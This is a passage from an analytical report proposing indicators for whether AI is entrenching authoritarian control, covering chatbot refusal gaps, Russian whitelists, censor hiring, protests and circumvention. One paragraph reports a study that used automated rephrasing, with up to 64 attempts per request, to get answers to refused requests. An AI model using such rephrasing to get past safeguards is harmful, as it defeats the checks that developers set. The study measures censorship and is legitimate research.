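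The criticism is stronger for self-censorship and manipulation, which nobody can count directly. Scores on the manipulation question have declined most consistently, and a scorer who has read a lot about fake accounts and AI-generated posts might become stricter without noticing. Freedom House campaigns for internet freedom and raises money to defend it, so it has some incentive to emphasise bad news. However, its scorers don't lower a score just because the news is bad. They left the US score at 73 in 2026, despite severe criticism of the government's treatment of activists and journalists, because they judged that the restrictions had persisted rather than worsened.

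## Which observations would confirm or refute a closing window?

The closing-window claim would be much more likely if chatbots in other countries shielded their governments as much as China's do, if governments limited people to approved websites even in ordinary times, and if large protests stopped winning concessions where police use AI most. It would be less likely if circumvention tools kept working, protests kept forcing leaders to back down, and new governments dismantled the controls they inherited. The signs in December 2026 are mixed. Russia has restricted much of its mobile internet, but it didn't need AI to do that, while Bangladesh has become more open since its government fell.

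### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator appears early enough for people to act on it. A leading indicator appears before the change it points to, and a lagging indicator appears after it. A police contract for monitoring software is a leading indicator because the police still have to install the software and learn to use it, while a fall in protests is a lagging one.

The indicator should also be visible to outsiders and hard for governments to fake. Volunteers can check whether a website opens on their phones, but not how well a police model predicts who will protest. Official announcements are easy to fake, especially in Russia, where agencies must report on their adoption of AI.

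Early signs are often the easiest to fake, since a ministry can announce a system long before it works. An early sign is therefore more reliable when paired with a later one that is harder to fake. For example, a city's renewal of a one-year contract for monitoring software is better evidence that the software is useful than the original contract.

Above all, the sign should be much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The number of chatbots that China's regulator has approved fails this test. It doubled in a year, but it would have risen quickly in any country where companies were rushing to launch chatbots.

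### How far one sign should move an estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think the claim has a 30% chance of being true. A certain sign has a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the sign is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true.

The sign then appears in 18 of the 30 worlds where the claim is true and in 14 of the 70 where it is false. If you see the sign, the chance that the claim is true is 18 in 32, or about 56%. If you look properly and don't see it, the chance is 12 in 68, or about 18%.

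A sign that is 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the estimate only from 30% to 34%. One that is ten times as likely would raise it to 81%. Two signs that are each three times as likely would raise it to 79%, but only if they are independent. A spread of whitelists and a fall in VPN use are not independent, because whitelists stop most VPNs from working, so counting both at full strength would count much of the same evidence twice.

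### Nine indicators

| Indicator | How to measure it | Latest reading | Would support the claim | Would count against it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of human censors | Count Chinese job advertisements the same way each year | 1.73 million in 2015–2022; companies were still hiring in 2025 | Hiring falls faster than in other jobs while the number of posts grows | Hiring keeps pace with the number of posts | Weak economy, outsourcing |
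| Time to deletion | Recheck new posts about an event every few seconds | Nearly 30% of Weibo deletions within half an hour in 2012 | Even new slang disappears within seconds | New slang survives for hours | Platforms block more posts before publication |
| Gap between refusals about home and foreign politics | Send identical requests with only the country changed | Liu and colleagues found 62 points for Chinese models in English | Models approved elsewhere protect their own governments | The gap shrinks, or stays confined to China | General caution, training data |
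| Approved chatbots compulsory, or foreign ones blocked | Read the rules and test access from inside the country | Russia's law took effect in September 2026, but key rules are missing | Ordinary users can reach only approved models | Rules cover only state systems | Foreign companies withdraw |
| Approved sites only, in ordinary times | Test many sites on many networks | 30% of mobile sessions in central Russia were unrestricted in July 2026 | Whitelists reach home connections and outlast the war | Most mobile sessions become unrestricted | Defence against drones |
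| Purchases and exports of LLM monitoring | Search for contracts, then for renewals | Chinese pilots and tenders; Russian export plans | Foreign buyers renew and expand | Pilots end without renewal | Prestige, corruption, ordinary policing |
| Protests that form and win concessions | List protests by size, demand and result | Success in Bangladesh in 2024, mass killing in Iran in 2026 | Success becomes rarer, mostly where police use AI heavily | Success stays as common there as elsewhere | Economic conditions, fear of being shot |
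| Successful circumvention | Combine surveys with traffic from the tools | 74.4% of Iranian internet users in June 2026 | Use falls although people still want blocked sites | Use survives each new filter | Price, lost funding, less demand |
| Reversals after a change of government | Check laws, equipment and access two years later | Bangladesh and the Gambia are more open | New rulers keep the old controls | Access improves and stays better | The sample leaves out rulers who never fell |

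The three strongest observations are the refusal gap, which tests what AI contributes; whitelists in ordinary times, which test how fast control is tightening; and protests that win concessions, which test whether people can still reverse that tightening.

### Refusals about home and abroad

Anyone who can use a model can measure its refusal gap, and a company can't easily hide the gap without lifting the restriction for its users too. But the result depends on the language and on what counts as a refusal. Liu and colleagues measured a gap of only about 20 points for Chinese models prompted in Chinese, slightly smaller than the 23-point gap for US models in English. Counting evasive answers as well as open refusals makes the Chinese-language gap larger, so future tests should count both.

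Finding the gap again in next year's Chinese models would add little, because everyone already expects it. A gap in models made for another government would be more informative, and Russia is the obvious place to look. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that the Russian company Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of a Qwen model, and that T-Bank and MTS also build on Qwen. The state-controlled bank Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but bases its design on DeepSeek's.

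A tester could ask Russian models built on Chinese ones to help plan the same lawful petition in Moscow, Beijing and Ottawa. If a model refused only for Beijing, it probably inherited a Chinese restriction and its Russian developer added little. If it refused only for Moscow, the developer had adapted it to protect the Russian government, which would be evidence that this kind of control is spreading.

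Small changes from year to year mean little. The 62-point estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain a difference of less than about 9 points between two tests of that size. Replacing one of the four models could also move the average.

How easily users can get around a refusal also matters. In a benchmark of 144 requests about authoritarian politics, Liu and colleagues used software to rephrase whatever a model had refused, with up to 64 attempts per request. This got an answer to 74.5% of the requests that Chinese models had refused in English. The result is preliminary, and these requests were not the ones used to measure the gap. If it holds up, the refusals slow users down more than they stop them. A sharp fall in that percentage would show that the restrictions had become harder to evade.

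### Whitelists in ordinary times

Iran used whitelists during a massacre and a war. A government that used them in a normal month would be accepting their economic cost permanently, which is much more likely if control is becoming entrenched than if the government is only reacting to a crisis.

Russia is closer to this than any other large country described here. According to dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026), the authorities began moving around 2024 from blocking particular sites to restricting connections by default. Kommersant's *Более 60% мобильных интернет-сессий в первом полугодии проходило с ограничениями* (2026), which uses data from the analytics company Vigo, reports that more than 60% of mobile sessions ran with restrictions in the first half of 2026. In July, only 30% of sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, were unrestricted, according to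 Kommersant. Some of the restricted sessions may have allowed access to more than the whitelisted sites.

Mobile traffic data support the same conclusion. The technology site CNews reported in July that traffic fell sharply across Russia in the first half of the year, and by 40% in some regions. It attributes the drop to the constant blocking.

The whitelist had only slightly more than 900 services in November, when the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said it had almost reached the technical limit of what mobile operators could handle (Kommersant quotes his speech). If he is right, the government can't prevent the harm from whitelisting by adding every service that people and businesses need. It will have to accept that harm, improve the equipment or reopen the network.

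The list also lets some banned content through. In August the ministry began acting against approved sites that carried such content, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that the ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of internet addresses, a plan the FSB had endorsed. This probably matters because unrelated sites often share an address, so a filter that lets through an approved shop's address may also let through a VPN server at the same address. Once approved sites have their own addresses, VPN servers can no longer get through this way. Researchers can watch for this change from outside by testing which addresses still open.

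The main rival explanation for the restrictions is defence against drones. Those in Ulyanovsk region are due to end with the war, so if they are still in place six months after a ceasefire, the war was not the whole reason. Restrictions on home broadband would also be hard to justify as drone defence, since a drone can't use a cable.

None of this shows that AI is entrenching control. Whitelisting reduces the need for sophisticated filters, so its spread supports the claim that control is tightening fast but slightly weakens the claim that AI is responsible.

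### Protests that win concessions

If a large protest forces a government to give up something it wanted to keep, the government's control isn't complete. Concessions are therefore the most direct test of whether the public can still reverse a government's decision.

The best cases are large protests in countries where police already use AI heavily. Counting protests alone isn't enough, because protests in a democracy are weak evidence about governments that voters can't remove. For example, Vesteinsson describes young people organising landmark protests online, including a nationwide Indian movement for educational and economic reform that calls itself the Cockroach Janta Party, but Indian politicians have to win elections.

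A Chinese county that pays workers their overdue wages loses little and may prevent a bigger protest, so this kind of concession can make a government more stable. Researchers should therefore record separately the cases in which national leaders reversed a policy they had recently defended, as China's leaders did with the Covid rules in 2022.

Estimates of how often protests succeed also need to include the protests that fail. Suppose there are 20 large protests in five years and six win a national concession. Newspapers report all six but only four of the other 14. Anyone relying on the newspapers would put the success rate at 60% instead of 30%. A government that got better at hiding failed protests would look weaker than it was.

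### Approved chatbots and foreign ones that disappear

Russia's new AI law will show whether another government can copy China's approval system. It took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers models with at least 1 billion parameters. Models with "sovereign" or "national" status get state support. To qualify, the developer must be a Russian company, keep users' data in Russia and pass an assessment against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

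The government hadn't yet adopted the procedure for this assessment when Kuteynikov and Popovets wrote in October. Under the scheme they describe, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get past its safeguards, and the ministry would decide. The ministry is working on the scheme with the FSB, and the plan includes a benchmark based on an official list of values. Once officials publish that benchmark, outsiders can compare it with China's 31 risks. A benchmark that covers criticism of the government will be an early and fairly reliable sign that the window is closing.

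So far, Russia has retreated from stricter rules. In June the newspaper Izvestia reported that the final bill dropped a planned ban on foreign models, left businesses free to choose, and let foreign systems already used in sensitive fields continue until 2032 if their data stayed in Russia. But the government can still name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed, such as state information systems, according to Interfax (2026). www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that under the June bill, the government's powers over how models are used start on 1 March 2027. How the government uses those powers that year will be much more informative than the law itself.

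Foreign chatbots can also become unavailable without any action by the government. CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reported on 1 December that new rules at Anthropic had cut off up to 90% of accounts in Russia. A user who loses Claude may end up with a Russian chatbot whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the indicator because foreign companies or governments could reverse a company's decision and would have far less influence over a Russian ban.

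Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) describes how Russia also wants to sell its state-controlled approach to AI abroad. Like China's plan to monitor minority languages along the Belt and Road, this is still an ambition. A signed contract would be better evidence of a closing window, and a renewed contract would be better still.

### Hiring and speed

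A fall in the hiring of censors would be good evidence that AI has made control cheaper, if the counts are comparable. The Open Technology Fund study used an AI classifier with several rounds of manual checks, and the classifier identified only about 560,000 advertisements with high confidence, roughly a third of the study's total. A repeat of the study with a stricter definition could show hiring falling by two-thirds when nothing had changed.

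The economy could also reduce hiring. Global Neighbours' *How AI is rewiring white collar work in China* cites figures from the job site Zhaopin showing that demand for editing work fell by 29% in the year to early 2026. Many workers there said that weak company revenue and the slow economy mattered more than AI. If advertisements for censors had fallen by 50% over the same period, they would have fallen by only about 30% relative to editing jobs. But AI is replacing editors too, so this comparison could hide part of AI's effect. A better comparison would also include jobs that AI barely affects, such as warehouse work.

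One of the researchers who timed Weibo's censors in 2012 reported in the BBC's *The astonishing speed of Chinese censorship* that about 5% of deletions came in the first eight minutes. A new study would need to time the deletion of posts about a fresh event, because old posts would distort an average over all deletions. Leberknight (2025) found in *Temporal Analysis and User Characteristics of Internet Censorship on Sina Weibo* that Weibo also censors posts months or years after publication. If nine posts disappear after ten seconds and one after 1,000 days, the average is 100 days but the median is ten seconds.

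Better software could even make deletion look slower, because posts that a filter stops before publication never enter the data, which leaves the difficult ones that people need longer to judge. By 2023 many popular Chinese platforms, including search engines and video sites, were also censoring without telling users, according to Batke and Edelson. Researchers therefore need to check each post from an account other than the author's. They could learn more by publishing test posts, as China's regulator arranged to do in 2020, but this would put anyone inside the country at risk.

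### Why calm is ambiguous

A low count of protests may mean that people are content, that they are afraid, or that news isn't getting out of the country, and the count alone can't be used to tell which.

A few years without nationwide protest are weak evidence that AI has made it impossible, even when the count of protests is accurate. China has had about two nationwide waves of political protest in the 37 years since 1989, counting the 1989 protests and the White Paper protests. If such waves came at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in any three years would be 85%, compared with 100% if AI had made them impossible. Three quiet years would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely if AI had ended nationwide protest, and would raise a 30% estimate that it had to about 34%.

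Surveys can sometimes distinguish contentment from fear. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see three harmless statements and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so they don't reveal their view on the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of people support the government. If 90% say they do when asked directly, many of them are probably hiding their views. The method works only if people trust it, and a government can forbid the survey.

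People who pay several times the old price for a VPN clearly want something the government blocks, even if no one is protesting. A fall in VPN use is harder to interpret, since people may have lost interest, run out of money or lost their connection. Lack of interest wasn't the reason if they quickly return to blocked sites whenever a filter breaks down, as Russia's did for a night in March 2026.

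Researchers need to check whether their sources are still working, because a fall in reported arrests means little if the local journalists who used to report them have left. Freedom House's pause in covering 34 countries will create the same kind of gap in the data.

### Telling AI's effect from repression in general

Arrests, shutdowns and whitelists can confirm that people are losing access to information, but governments used all of them before they had LLMs. The refusal gap, renewed contracts for LLM monitoring, and reduced hiring of censors while posts increase are much better evidence of AI's role.

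For everything in between, it helps to compare places that adopted the software with similar places that did not, before and after adoption. In an invented example, ten of 20 similar cities start using LLM monitoring in 2027. Protests lasting more than a day then fall from 40 a year to 28 in those ten cities, and from 40 to 34 in the other ten. Something other than the software, such as a new law or a better economy, probably explains a fall of six in both groups. The further fall of six in the monitored cities is the best estimate of the software's effect.

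Even that estimate could be too high. Police tend to buy surveillance technology after unrest, and unrest often dies down on its own, so protests in those cities might have fallen further anyway. It would help to check whether protest trends in the ten cities already differed before 2027, and whether police there also got more officers.

### Tests for the end of 2027 and 2029

Some forecasts exist, but they are hard to score. Ryan and colleagues expect future technology to minimise China's dependence on human reviewers, but they don't give a date. Russia aims to block 92% of VPNs by 2030, but that target measures the censor's work rather than whether people can still reach blocked sites.

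The tests below are new proposals, and their thresholds are judgements that others may want to change. Arguing about them now is better than arguing after the results are known. A result between a test's two thresholds should leave an estimate roughly unchanged.

| By the end of | Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Refusal gap of Russian-approved models for requests about Russia, counting evasions | At least 30 points | Less than 10 points |
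| 2027 | Russian rules on compulsory models | Cover chatbots that the public uses | Cover only state systems, or don't exist |
| 2027 | Unrestricted mobile sessions in central Russia | Still below 40%, with whitelists on home broadband too | Above 70% |
| 2027 | Chinese advertisements for censors since 2022, compared with jobs that AI barely affects | Down by at least half, with no fall in posts | Down by less than a fifth |
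| 2027 | Iranian internet users who use circumvention tools | Below 50%, with use of foreign platforms also falling | Above 65% |
| 2029 | Governments other than China's that test chatbots politically before release, with a refusal gap to match | At least five | One or none |
| 2029 | Foreign governments that have renewed contracts for LLM monitoring | At least ten | Two or fewer, after a thorough search |
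| 2029 | Share of large protests that win national concessions where police use AI heavily, compared with 2015–2024 | Falls by half, and much less elsewhere | Doesn't fall, or falls equally everywhere |
| 2029 | Circumvention under a whitelist lasting at least a month | No tool keeps 100,000 users connected | At least one does |
| 2029 | Countries where a repressive government lost power in 2024–2027 | Most successors keep its main controls | Most have removed them |

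The 30-point threshold for Russian models is higher than the 23-point gap that US models showed for China, so ordinary caution is unlikely to produce a gap that large. If Russia has approved no models by then, the test cannot be run, though the delay would suggest that China's system is hard to copy.

Bangladesh is an early case for the last test. In December 2025 its interim government reportedly banned telecommunications shutdowns, but Vesteinsson notes that the government hadn't published the final text. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, long in opposition, won the election two months later. If the new government doesn't cut the internet during its first large protests, the improvement will have lasted under a government that didn't introduce it.

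One positive result shouldn't count as confirmation. If each of the five tests for 2027 had an independent 10% chance of supporting the claim by accident, there would be a 41% chance of at least one false positive. The results also have to cover different parts of the claim. Positive results from both the Russian whitelist test and the Iranian circumvention test would show that access was shrinking, but not that AI was the cause. Showing AI's role would also require a positive result from the refusal gap or hiring test, and showing permanence would require positive results from the tests on protests and successors as well.
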